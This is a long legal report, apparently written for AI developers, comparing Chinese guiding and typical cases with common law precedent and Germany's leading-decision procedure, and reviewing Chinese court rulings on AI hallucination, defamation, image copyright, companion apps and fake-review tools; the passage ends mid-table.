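About seven in ten of the judgments that could have applied the rule in Guiding Case 24 reproduced its language without citing it, so a study of citations would have missed all of them. In one case, a woman had dislocated her hip in a road accident, and the defendant's insurer argued that it should pay less because she had broken a bone in the same area fifteen years earlier. The court rejected the argument in a passage that differs by only a few words from the reasons in Guiding Case 24, but it never mentioned that case.

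The judges appear to have borrowed these arguments from the guiding case. The researchers searched judgments of all dates for the case's legal arguments and found more than 300 matches, none from before the SPC published it. The search does not show how many of these judges would have reached the same result without the case, but their copying suggests that they at least found its justification useful.

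Judges handled the food-label case differently. In 76 of the 78 confirmed matches, they took its definitions but attributed them to the national labelling standard or its official guide. One Beijing court had to decide whether a bottle of tea-seed and olive oil gave undue emphasis to the olives. Its list of factors to consider, including colour, font size and graphics, came from the guiding case, but the court attributed the list to the labelling standard, so its judgment appeared to apply only written rules.

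Chen and colleagues attribute this silence largely to judges' incentives. Courts assess judges partly on how many of their decisions are appealed or reversed. A judgment that contradicts a guiding case invites an appeal, so following the case is safer. But citing it earns no extra credit, the winning side will not complain if it is left out, and some judges believe that a citation gives the losing side one more thing to attack.

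This partly reconciles the study with Xu's. Some of the 524 courts that ignored a citation may still have applied the rule, and Xu acknowledges that his method cannot detect implicit influence. But the two guiding cases in the text-reuse study were among the most cited in the country, and Beijing and Shanghai had encouraged judges to consult earlier cases before the national rules did. Even for Guiding Case 60, only about one relevant judgment in ten borrowed from the case without credit. The seven-in-ten rate may therefore not be typical.

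### How far judges stretch an example

An AI developer's dispute will seldom match an official example as closely as one traffic accident matches another. Xu's reading of the judgments suggests that courts become much less willing to follow a guiding case as the facts become less similar. Courts generally confined Guiding Case 24 to road accidents, and one refused to apply it when a child playing with a twig had injured another person's eye. Even in road accidents, some judges distinguished between osteoporosis, which they treated as normal ageing, and illnesses such as serious heart disease, and sometimes cut compensation by 80 or 90 per cent on that basis. In an exceptional case, one local court extended Guiding Case 24 to an injury caused by an animal, and an appeal court upheld the judgment.

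A court could read Guiding Case 271, on the drunk driver in the passenger seat, just as narrowly and decline to apply its rule to a Level 3 car or a delivery robot with a remote operator. The manufacturer's lawyers could argue from the case, but they could not be sure the court would follow it.

Judges can also turn an example into a checklist. In Guiding Case 15, three companies had mixed their staff, business and finances so thoroughly that the court held them jointly liable for one another's debts. Some judges have since refused to impose joint liability unless all three overlap, although the guiding case contains no such requirement. If the SPC published a case in which a chatbot provider escaped liability because it had a content filter, a warning to users and a complaints channel, a later judge might hold a small provider liable for lacking one of them, even if the other two were adequate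 for its service.

Xu found no case in which an appeal court expressly overruled a lower court's interpretation of a guiding case, so a company that thinks judges have misunderstood an example may have to wait for the SPC to replace it.

### The cases that the parties never see

Similar-case searches are harder to study than guiding cases but may matter more. Litigants asked for a search or submitted similar cases in 2,626 of the cases in Xu's second group, and courts did not respond in 2,458 of these, or 94 per cent. (Xu's figure of 85 per cent is again a share of the whole group.) Judges have no duty to answer such requests, and as one intermediate court pointed out, a judge may have done a search without mentioning it in the judgment.

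Courts openly discussed similar cases, or a search for them, in 425 cases over 17 months, compared with only 271 cases over three years in which they engaged with guiding cases. But they almost never named the similar cases. The judge's analysis normally goes into an internal part of the court file that the parties and their lawyers cannot read.

Some of these unnamed cases probably carry more weight than the official examples. One trial judge in Hubei province wrote that a decision of the intermediate court directly above had "weak, latent binding force". That court would hear any appeal, so the judge had reason to care about its views. Appeal courts have also sent cases back because the trial court had not searched for similar ones, and they used stricter language about this than about failures to respond to guiding cases. A chatbot company that expects lawsuits in Hangzhou would therefore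 benefit from reading the Hangzhou appeal court's ordinary judgments as well as the SPC's examples.

Judges also search earlier cases for facts. A court in Liaoning found the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry this way. Courts routinely check how many earlier claims a shopper has brought before deciding whether they are a genuine consumer or make a business of suing over defective goods. When one shopper objected that this invaded her privacy, the appeal court replied that the lower court was doing its job. A judge could search an AI provider's earlier cases in the same way. The accountant whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud might not know that the provider had lost similar claims elsewhere, but the judge could find out in minutes.

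### What the data leave out

All of this research depends on the judgments that courts choose to publish. The official website was never complete, with estimated coverage of up to 70 per cent in some years and regions. From around 2021, coverage fell below 10 per cent in some areas, such as lawsuits against government bodies. Xu's sample largely predates the decline, but it includes about 43 per cent of the explicit references in the annual counts for the same three years. The missing judgments may differ from the published ones, particularly in politically sensitive disputes.

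Xu's data and the text-reuse results both stop in 2021, before the People's Court Case Database opened in 2024. Finder (2024) gathered judges' impressions of the database in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, but there seems to be no published study of how often judges have applied its reference cases. Citation counts would help little, because judges draw on these cases without citing them. Chen and colleagues' method would work better, since a program could search later judgments for the edited text of each reference case.

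The gap is wider for typical cases, such as the eight on AI that the Beijing Internet Court published. Judges have no duty to follow a typical case or to answer a litigant who relies on one, and Xu excluded citations of them from his sample. The available figures therefore describe the official examples that judges have the strongest reason to consider. Courts may still use typical cases heavily when an AI dispute is new and they have no other example to follow, but no study has yet measured whether they do.

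## How common law precedent differs

An English or American judge who ignores a binding precedent makes a legal error, and an appeal court can reverse the judgment. Chinese judges face little risk of reversal for ignoring a guiding case, and when litigants cited guiding cases between 2019 and 2021, judges usually did not respond. But no official writes out the rule in a common law precedent, so companies have to work it out themselves, often from a long judgment about somebody else's product.

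### How one decision controls the next

The force of a precedent depends on where the court stands in the hierarchy. As Grant Lamond explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a US federal trial judge must follow the court of appeals for the judge's own region, or circuit, and the English Court of Appeal must follow the UK Supreme Court. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have particular grounds for overruling them. A ruling by a single trial judge in San Francisco binds no other judge. Since the federal appeals court for New York does not bind judges in California, a chatbot provider can face different rules in the two states until the US Supreme Court settles the question.

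Within these limits, a later court must follow a binding precedent even if it thinks the earlier judges got the law wrong.

Only the holding has this force. Suppose the chatbot that falsely accused an accountant of fraud had a content filter and warned users that its answers could be wrong, but the provider left her complaint unread for six weeks. An appeal court holds the provider liable because it ignored her complaint. The judges add that they would probably have ruled the same way after two weeks. Their comment about two weeks is a passing remark, or *obiter dictum*, because they did not need it to decide a case about a six-week delay. Later judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

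Judges rarely label the holding, and when they do, their exact words are not binding. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. Later judges had to decide whether the case was about drinks, about everything people consume, or about any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The ruling for the accountant could likewise apply to chatbots, to all generative AI, or to every company that publishes statements automatically. The judges' reasons will usually favour one of these readings without ruling out the others. The SPC's editors avoid this problem by printing the main points above each guiding case.

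Many judgments create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. If the accountant and the provider had argued only about whether she sent a complaint, the judgment would have added nothing to the law.

A court can avoid following a binding precedent by distinguishing it, and even a trial judge can distinguish a decision of the highest court. Lamond sets out two limits on this power. The later court may add conditions to the earlier holding but not remove any, and its narrower rule must still produce the original result on the original facts. A judge could therefore hold that a provider who ignores a complaint is liable unless the claimant tricked the chatbot into making the statement. The judge could not make an exception for providers with a content filter, because the accountant's provider had one and lost.

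Overruling removes a precedent altogether. A higher court can overrule a lower court's decision, and some appeal courts can overrule their own, usually only if they find the earlier decision plainly wrong. Overruling normally applies to the past as well as the future, so a company that relied on the old precedent may learn that its conduct was unlawful all along.

### Rules or reasons

Legal philosophers disagree about what a later court has to respect in a precedent. Some think a precedent lays down a rule, much as a short statute would. Alexander and Sherwin (2008), in *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law*, see only two plausible ways for common law judges to reason. Judges can decide what is best all things considered, giving earlier decisions whatever weight they naturally deserve, or they can treat the rules that earlier courts announced as "serious rules of decision" and use their own judgment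 only where no rule applies. Alexander (2011), in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, compared three models of precedent and found only one both coherent and able to constrain a judge.

Frederick Schauer also treats precedents as rules, but softer ones, with a presumption against exceptions. Schauer (2007) argues in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that following a precedent differs from drawing an analogy, because judges must follow a binding precedent even when they disagree with it.

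Judges do not treat precedent as the rule account describes, though companies would benefit if they did, because every provider that ignored a complaint for six weeks would know it was liable. Judges distinguish earlier cases freely, with no visible presumption against it. On the rule account, this would mean that a trial judge can rewrite a Supreme Court rule but not overrule it. Lawyers instead regard the exception a court makes when it distinguishes a case as already part of the law.

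Lamond's encyclopedia entry is not a neutral survey, because he has proposed a different account himself, but its description of everyday practice is hard to dispute. In his view, a precedent is a decision about which reasons were stronger on the facts of that case, and later courts must treat it as correct. The philosopher John Horty has turned this idea into a formal model, in which each decision ranks the reason that justified the result above all the losing side's reasons combined. A later court may decide as it likes as long as it doesn't contradict an earlier court's ranking.

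In the accountant's case, the court gave more weight to the ignored complaint than to the filter and the warning combined, so the complaint must also outweigh either safeguard alone. The table shows how this applies to providers that reach court later.

| Later provider | In its favour | Against it | What the court must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warning only | Ignored a complaint | Hold it liable |
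| B | Filter and warning | Ignored a complaint and had repeated the error | Hold it liable |
| C | Filter and warning; the claimant tricked the chatbot | Ignored a complaint | Decide either way |
| D | Filter and warning | Answered the complaint after six days | Decide either way |

Provider A must lose, because it has less in its favour than a provider that already lost. If the court finds for provider C, it rules that the claimant's trick outweighs the ignored complaint, and later courts must respect that ranking too. The judge can decide provider D's case either way, because the reason that decided the accountant's case is missing.

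On this account, a ruling against a careful company constrains later courts more than a ruling against a careless one. If the accountant's provider had had no safeguards, its loss would not have settled whether a good filter could make up for an ignored complaint.

The example assumes that a safeguard is either present or absent. Real filters catch anything from a few errors to nearly all of them, and provider A could argue that its warning was much clearer than the first provider's. Horty has extended the model to factors that come in degrees, but the extended model is more complicated, and a company would find it harder to tell which earlier defendant it resembles.

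Judges who think a precedent was wrong are also a problem for the model, because they could use any difference to avoid following it, for instance that the accountant's case concerned a text chatbot and the new one a voice assistant. Lamond replies that a difference counts only if it would justify another result even if the earlier decision was right. A voice assistant that ignores complaints does no less harm than a text chatbot that does so, and the judge would therefore have to follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

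The two camps are closer than they appear, because Horty has proved that his model allows exactly the same decisions as a rule account in which later courts may narrow a rule within the two limits on distinguishing. The philosophers still disagree mainly about whether to allow narrowing at all, and courts plainly do allow it. A precedent therefore gives an AI developer less certainty than a fixed rule would. The developer can be sure of the result only if its case is no stronger than that of a company that lost, or no weaker than that of one that won.

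### Which disputes become precedents

Common law systems also select their examples, but the selection is spread among many people with different aims, starting with the parties. If an AI developer expects to lose an appeal that would set an unfavorable precedent, it can settle that case and fight the ones it expects to win. A company that faces hundreds of similar claims has good reason to do this, while a single claimant usually cares only about her own compensation. Over time, the published precedents may come to favor such companies.

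There is no official count of how often this happens. US federal appeals courts closed 40,411 appeals in the year to September 2025, and 14,442 of them ended without a ruling on the merits, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-1*. Most appeals over claims against AI developers would be ordinary private civil appeals, and 43 per cent of those (4,676 of 10,766) ended that way. Some of these appellants settled, while others missed a deadline or brought an appeal that the court had no power to hear. The figures also leave out every claim settled before an appeal.

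The judges who decide a US appeal also choose whether their opinion will count as precedent. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* shows that 85.9 per cent of merits rulings in the same year were unpublished. Anyone can usually read an unpublished opinion online, but it doesn't bind later judges. Lawyers may still cite it as persuasive, much as Chinese lawyers cite typical cases. More than 1,100 of the 24,318 rulings came with no explanation.

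The share of rulings that are unpublished varies by region, from 61.9 per cent in the First Circuit, based in Boston, to 92.2 per cent in the Ninth, which covers California and therefore many of the largest AI developers. Only 405 of the Ninth Circuit's 5,200 rulings became precedents. Most of the rest probably applied settled law to routine facts, but a court can also use an unpublished opinion to resolve an awkward dispute without setting a precedent.

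Top courts are the most selective. The US Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 Terms, while the twelve regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*. The UK Supreme Court likewise takes only appeals that raise an important point of law. These top courts' yearly output is similar in size to the SPC's output of guiding cases. But the SPC picks finished judgments whose outcomes it already knows, whereas the US Supreme Court picks a question, often one on which lower courts disagree, and hears both sides before answering it. Its answer may be unexpected, even to the lawyers who asked it to take the case.

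American courts have another method for mass claims. Suppose 4,000 families sue the provider of a companion chatbot over harm to their children. A single judge can take charge of all the federal claims and send perhaps six of them to trial first. These *bellwether trials* show both sides how juries react to the evidence. The parties use the verdicts to estimate what the remaining claims are worth, and often then settle them together. If each side picks its strongest claims for trial, the verdicts will be a poor guide to the typical family's claim, so judges sometimes choose at random or let each side strike out some of the other's picks.

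A bellwether verdict binds only the families in that trial and the provider. The jury gives no reasons, so another developer could learn that a jury awarded five million dollars but not which design choice persuaded it. A lawyer can usually learn more from the judge's written rulings during the case, such as those on whether the law allows the claims at all. The verdict may still frighten companies more than a precedent would, because it puts a dollar amount on the risk.

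### Germany's leading decisions

Countries without binding precedent often rely on cases more than their official legal theory suggests. French tort law rests on five short articles of the civil code, and lawyers there regularly cite earlier decisions in court, although the judgments do not mention them. Germany has gone further and lets its highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), formally choose a pending case as a guide.

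In mass litigation, such as the thousands of claims over manipulated diesel engines, lower courts needed an answer from the BGH, but a party could prevent one by withdrawing its appeal or settling before the court ruled. German lawyers call this "flight from the appeal", according to *Stellungnahme Allgayer*, an expert statement to parliament. An AI developer could use the same tactic against the accountant.

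Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) can choose a pending appeal that raises questions important to many other cases and publish an order setting out the facts and the questions. If the parties then settle or withdraw, the BGH still answers the questions in a reasoned written decision, without a hearing, and any settlement stands. In the meantime, lower courts can pause similar cases after hearing the parties, unless a party objects and shows weighty reasons. The government's draft had required both parties to agree to a pause.

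A leading decision has no formal binding force. The Bundestag's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2023), describes it as a guide for lower courts and the public, and estimates that the BGH would issue about 25 a year. The government also calculated large savings in legal fees by assuming each decision would spare the courts and the parties 2,000 disputes, but it called this scenario fictional.

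The law took effect on 31 October 2024, and the BGH used it the same day in a case against Facebook. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's tool for finding contacts and collected the profiles that matched. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online. The claimant had hidden his phone number from other users but left a separate default setting on "all", so anyone who entered the number could find him. A court in Bonn awarded him 250 euros, but the appeal court in Cologne overturned the award.

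In *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook* (2024), the BGH asked whether Facebook's default setting had broken European data protection law, whether merely losing control of one's data counts as damage, and how to value that damage. It also asked how precisely claimants must set out their claims and whether they could sue over harm that had not yet happened. The BGH had 25 further appeals about the same leak, and lower courts had several thousand claims. It refused to consult the parties before choosing the case, reasoning that a hearing would defeat the law's purpose of getting a quick answer regardless of the parties' tactics.

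Eighteen days later, the BGH ruled that loss of control alone can be damage and suggested about 100 euros in compensation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The claimant also won on future damage, on part of Facebook's use of his data and on his legal costs. One appeal court had counted more than 6,000 parallel claims. If all of them succeeded at that rate, Facebook would owe only about 600,000 euros in compensation. The ruling matters more to companies because far more affected people had not sued.

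The case did not test the new power because neither side withdrew, so the BGH answered the questions in an ordinary judgment, as the editorial *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025) points out. Perhaps the parties saw no point in withdrawing when the court would answer anyway, but they might have stayed without the new law. A company can also still settle before the BGH selects a case, because the court must first wait for the other side's response or until a month after that side has received the grounds of appeal.

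Lower courts have nonetheless used the ruling much as common law judges use a precedent. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) cited the BGH's leading decision but rejected a claim over leaked Facebook data. As an English judge would put it, the court distinguished the earlier case. The leaked record held only the claimant's phone number and gender, without a name, and the court found that she had suffered no damage.

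Germany combines features of both systems. As in China, a top court deliberately chooses the exemplary case. But German lower courts have no formal duty to follow it, whereas Chinese courts must follow a guiding case when the facts and law are similar. The BGH also chooses the case before deciding it, publicly states which questions it wants to answer, and writes the reasons itself after reading both sides' arguments. German courts could use this procedure for AI disputes once enough similar claims reached the BGH.

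### The two systems compared

| | Chinese guiding case | Common law precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The SPC, from finished judgments | The parties, by appealing instead of settling; appeal judges, by publishing; top courts, by choosing appeals |
| Who edits it | The SPC's Case Guidance Office | Nobody; later courts work out the holding |
| When it appears | Months or years after the judgment | With the judgment |
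| Whether a lower court may depart from it | Not if facts and law are similar, but appeal courts seldom enforce this | Only by distinguishing it |
| How it is corrected | The SPC replaces it, or a new law, regulation or judicial interpretation displaces it | A court with the power overrules it, or the legislature changes the law |
| Whether the full reasoning is public | Only if the original judgment is online; the example contains an edited version | Yes, in the published opinion |

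## What Chinese rulings tell AI developers

Most Chinese rulings on generative AI come from lower courts. Many come from the internet courts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, which specialise in online disputes and usually decide a copyright claim within a few months. Other civil litigation takes six months to two years, according to *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (Yiu and Bond, 2024). Developers have good reason to read these courts' judgments, because the guiding cases closest to AI concern data and assisted driving rather than chatbots or image generators.

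### Ultraman, Medusa and three image platforms

A Shanghai company holds the exclusive right to license the Japanese superhero Ultraman in China. In early 2024 it sued the operator of a website that offered a chatbot and an image generator. The operator had connected its site to another firm's image model instead of building its own. When the licence holder typed "generate an Ultraman Dyna", the site returned a picture much like the protected character.

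The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024, about a month after the company filed its claim. It held that the operator had itself copied and adapted the character, which is direct infringement. The court reasoned that the system had generated the pictures autonomously in response to what users typed, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a Chambers guide. The operator was liable even though the model belonged to someone else. The court ordered it to block such pictures, for instance with keyword filters, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars) of the 300,000 claimed.

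To decide damages, the court asked whether the operator had taken reasonable care. It looked to the 2023 rules on generative AI services, which Yiu and Bond summarise as requiring a complaints channel, warnings to users against infringing others' rights, and conspicuous labels on AI output. A developer could meet all of these requirements within weeks. The ruling also shows that renting a model does not pass the liability to the supplier, so a developer would want a contract that makes the supplier share the cost.

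The platform in the Hangzhou case, Tentacle AI, let users train *LoRAs*, small add-ons that make a large image model reproduce a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and shared the results, and the platform showed Ultraman pictures and models to other users. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) describes AI pictures on the homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The platform argued that it supplied a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that users had chosen all the training pictures, and that it had a takedown procedure and a copyright clause in its user agreement.

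The platform lost in September 2024 and again on appeal that December. (Most accounts date the appeal ruling to 30 December, but the lawyers Song and Wang give 20 December.) The courts held it liable for contributory infringement because it should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective measures against it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the platform had a higher duty of care because the add-ons reproduced Ultraman accurately every time, which made infringement easy to foresee, and because it earned money from memberships and points. It had to pay 30,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed.

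In November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai cleared a similar platform. A user had trained add-ons on images of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published the add-ons for others to use. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), an automatically written entry in an incident database, reports that the user had to pay 50,000 yuan. The platform owed nothing, because it had a complaints mechanism and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and the court found no evidence of fault. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May that an appeal court had upheld both results.

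| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pictures | Another firm's general image model | Add-ons trained by users on the platform | Add-ons trained by a user on the platform |
| Platform's liability | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement | None |
| Who paid | Platform, 10,000 yuan | Platform, 30,000 yuan | User, 50,000 yuan |

The facts partly explain why the Hangzhou platform lost and the Shanghai platform won. A platform that displays Ultraman pictures to its visitors can hardly claim not to know about them. But the Hangzhou platform lost even though, by its own account, it had a takedown procedure and a copyright clause. The Shanghai judgment was not public when Li and colleagues wrote, so outsiders could not check whether that platform had also promoted copied characters. A developer would be unwise to rely on a takedown procedure and a copyright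 clause alone.

The Guangzhou ruling is harder to reconcile with the other two. The defendant only passed requests to someone else's model, so it had less control over the pictures than the Hangzhou platform, yet the court treated it as the direct infringer. Perhaps this was because no user had trained an Ultraman model, so there was nobody else whose infringement the operator could have helped. The court's stated reason, that the system generated the pictures autonomously, would apply to every image generator. Li and colleagues conclude from the three cases that a platform is not directly liable for what users generate unless it supplies infringing training data, directly controls the generation or colludes with users. The Guangzhou operator does not easily fit any of these exceptions, so this principle describes the two later rulings better than the first.

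Lawyers have also read more about training into these cases than the courts decided. The law firm CMS calls the Hangzhou ruling China's first judgment that training on copyrighted works is fair use. The judges favoured a more lenient standard for training than for output, because AI development needs huge amounts of data. But the platform had to pay for what it let people publish, and its users had supplied the pictures. Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices* sees a similar signal in the Guangzhou court's refusal to order the deletion of training data, but the court refused because the defendant had not trained the model. A developer that copies a studio's films to build its own model cannot rely on either ruling with much confidence.

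None of the three appears to be a guiding case. On output, they still fairly clearly support blocking well-known characters by name, removing copies promptly after a complaint, and never featuring them on the homepage. Prompt action also helped an AI search service that had displayed links to pirated television programmes. A court excused the service because it had reacted quickly and had not intended any infringement, according to another automatically written entry, OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026).

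### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. He objected, but the chatbot kept repeating the claim. When he produced proof, it offered 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim. It announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect, according to a note in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), so Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, must be wrong to date the ruling to January 2026.

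The promise did not bind the provider, because software has no legal personality and cannot make a commitment of its own. The company also had not used the chatbot to convey an offer, and the court thought no user could reasonably rely on such a statement. This reasoning might not protect a shop that programs its chatbot to offer refunds, because the shop would have decided in advance what the chatbot could promise.

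The judges then said that a provider's duty of care varies with the content and the service. Providers must strictly review illegal and harmful content. They need not guarantee that ordinary answers are accurate, because nobody can check every answer to every possible question, but their technical measures must meet the industry standard. When a question affects personal safety or property, they must give a specific warning in addition to the general notice about the limits of the output. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

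The provider met these duties. It had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface, had completed the security filing that regulators require, and could prove that it used several layers of safeguards. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that Liang also failed to show harm, because the false campus had not affected his later decisions. The court published the ruling as a typical case, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Developers have reason to keep dated copies of every warning and records of every safeguard, because a court may ask for them.

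### The lawyer and the explosion

A real case closely resembles the accountant's claim. In September 2024 a lawyer in Nanjing looked himself up on Baidu, the Chinese search company. He found an "AI smart answer" with a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes and a statement that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. He sued in the court of Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area, demanding deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan.

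Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable at this early stage of the technology, and that the law should treat the company as a neutral provider of technical services. The court found that Baidu had defamed the plaintiff and ordered a written apology. It awarded no money because he had not proved his losses, and it did not order deletion because Baidu had already removed the answer. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had upheld the judgment by early May 2026.

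The courts distinguished gathering information from producing it. A traditional search engine lists what other people have published, but Baidu had combined text and a photograph into a new statement and displayed it publicly, so it had a greater duty to check the content. The same distinction explains why the lawyer lost the rest of his case, which concerned Baidu search suggestions that also linked his name with prison.

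*"AI幻觉"编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), from the court newspaper 人民法院报, calls this a typical case, apparently in the everyday sense, since it names no official batch. It also simplifies the facts in a way that could mislead an engineer. It says that the AI invented the prison sentence and that no such judgment existed, but 红星新闻's *"AI智能回答"误称律师"获刑三年"被认定侵权* (2026) describes a screenshot in which the answer links to a criminal judgment in an explosion case under the same name. Baidu argued on appeal that its model had attached the lawyer's photograph to a namesake's record. If so, checking that the source and the photograph concerned the same person would have prevented the error, but checking only that the source existed would not.

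The accounts of his complaints differ as well. The newspaper reported that he complained after seeing the answer and the company did nothing. According to 红星新闻, the judgment dates his formal letter to 27 September, three days before the disputed answer, and mentions replies by telephone and email. He said the false results kept coming back. Either way, the reported reasoning is based on what Baidu had produced, not on a failure to act after notice, so handling complaints quickly would not have been a complete defence.

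Baidu missed the ten-day deadline for the apology and sent one only after the lawyer asked the court to enforce the judgment. By 22 September 2026 it had also applied for a retrial. When a 红星新闻 reporter asked Baidu's AI chat service about the lawyer that day, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, although it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is an easy way to avoid repeating an error, but it also hides accurate information about everyone who shares that name. The lawyer has said he may sue over this too.

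The Hangzhou and Nanjing rulings are compatible in principle, since both required fault. In the Hangzhou case, Liang was a user who had read the warnings and lost nothing. The Nanjing lawyer was a third party whose reputation suffered, and no notice to users could have protected him. A false criminal record is also an obvious danger. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in the court newspaper, argues that providers should foresee errors about criminal records and privacy and build in filters, fact-checking and quick correction.

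But the judges treated the immaturity of the technology differently. In Hangzhou it was one reason to find the provider not at fault, while in Nanjing it reduced what Baidu had to do without excusing the company. The Nanjing court also relied on the public display of the answer, so it is unclear what would happen if a chatbot made the same statement privately to one person.

People who publish a chatbot's text have to check it themselves. A man made a video about a dead livestreamer from an AI-written script, which claimed that the streamer's team had pushed him to keep working against medical advice. The chatbot had searched several published articles before revising the script, but the man had verified nothing. The Beijing Internet Court ordered him to apologise and pay compensation to the streamer's agency, as it reported in March 2026 in *AI生成不是免责事由*. The chatbot's provider was not a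 defendant.

### Who owns a generated picture

In February 2023 a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion, an image model, to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online. A blogger surnamed Liu cut off Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that Li owned the copyright. He had chosen the model, written prompts for what he wanted and did not want, set the parameters and adjusted the result, and the court found that these choices expressed his own taste. It held that the model could not be an author because Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors. The court ordered Liu to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan.

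Li also had a duty to disclose that he had used AI, as CMS notes. The ruling was good news for developers, because customers are more willing to pay for pictures they can own.

Later courts have demanded more proof. In September 2025 the same court rejected a claim because the plaintiff could not produce complete records of how the picture was made. Li and colleagues describe a general shift from accepting basic human selection to demanding evidence of creative control. They add that a claimant who can't reproduce a picture from the same prompts may lose. In *Li v. Liu*, small changes to the prompts had produced different pictures, which helped show that the user's choices mattered. Variation between outputs can therefore help or hurt a claimant, depending on whether the claimant can show what caused it.

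In November 2025, a Shanghai court rejected a company's claim to copyright in the prompts it had typed into Midjourney, an image generator. The court held that a loose list of descriptions is an idea rather than an original expression. The ruling does not contradict *Li v. Liu*, because someone without copyright in a prompt could still own the copyright in the resulting picture. City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* reports that the Shanghai High People's Court later included the dispute among its typical intellectual property cases.

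The Beijing court republished *Li v. Liu* as a typical case on 10 September 2025. That month it also rejected the claimant who had no records. A developer who read only *Li v. Liu* would have missed the stricter requirement in the other ruling. The sensible response to both rulings is a feature that saves each prompt, setting and revision and lets the customer export them.

### Faces, companions and a suspected robot

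*Li v. Liu* was one of eight typical AI cases that the court published that day. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that these cases may have limited authority unless the SPC has also selected them. The SPC had selected two of the eight, one on cloning a voice actor's voice and one on AI companions.

The case on AI companions concerned an accounting app that let users create companions modelled on real people. Many users chose the same well-known public figure. They uploaded portraits and phrases, and the app sorted this material, used it in conversations and recommended the character to other users. The company called itself a technical service, but the court held that it had organised the infringement through its product design, and ordered a public apology and compensation. This is also a reference case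 for Beijing courts, so it has the strongest official backing of the eight. A developer of companion apps should get consent before offering a character based on a living person, even if users supply all the pictures.

Engineers might not expect that using a person's face without consent can be unlawful even when the face does not appear in the product, as the Beijing court held in the face-swapping case. A company replaced the face in a video blogger's clips with another one and charged users to insert their own. The blogger lost on portrait rights because the remaining make-up, costume and lighting were not enough to identify the person in the clips. But the company had processed the blogger's facial data without consent, so it had to apologise in writing and pay for emotional distress. The court rejected its argument that a third party had supplied the technology. Chinese courts have been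 fairly lenient, by contrast, about the use of copyrighted works as training material.

In another of the eight cases, a platform's detection software flagged a user's 200-word post as AI-written, and the platform hid the post and suspended the account for a day. The court accepted that platforms may use such software but ordered this one to restore the post because the platform could not explain the decision. The platform had submitted the algorithm's official registration, but the judges could not see how this was relevant to the dispute. The chatbot provider in Hangzhou, by contrast, had benefited from its filing with regulators. Compliance paperwork may help to show general care, but it does not justify a particular automated decision.

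### Fake reviews to order

In May 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) in *China Daily* reported a ruling against two companies that ran an AI writing tool. With one click, the tool produced product recommendations and travel guides in the style of a large social media platform. Members paid between 40 and 168 yuan. The platform's operator sued, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan for unfair competition. The court treated the collection of genuine recommendations that the platform had spent years building as a legally protected competitive interest.

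The companies also argued that their tool was neutral. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge at the court, said that neutral technology can still have a non-neutral use, depending on where it is used and whom it targets. The court considered whether the service encouraged people to publish posts not based on real experience, and whether it did so for profit. A general chatbot that can write a restaurant review is in a much safer position than a product advertised as writing posts in one platform's tone. Providers should also warn users about the limits of the output, forbid its use for false information and follow the rules of the platforms they target.

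### Guiding cases on data

In August 2025 the SPC issued six guiding cases on data rights, its first on the subject. They are the highest-ranking rulings in this area but cover AI the least. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* summarises them.

| Dispute | Result |
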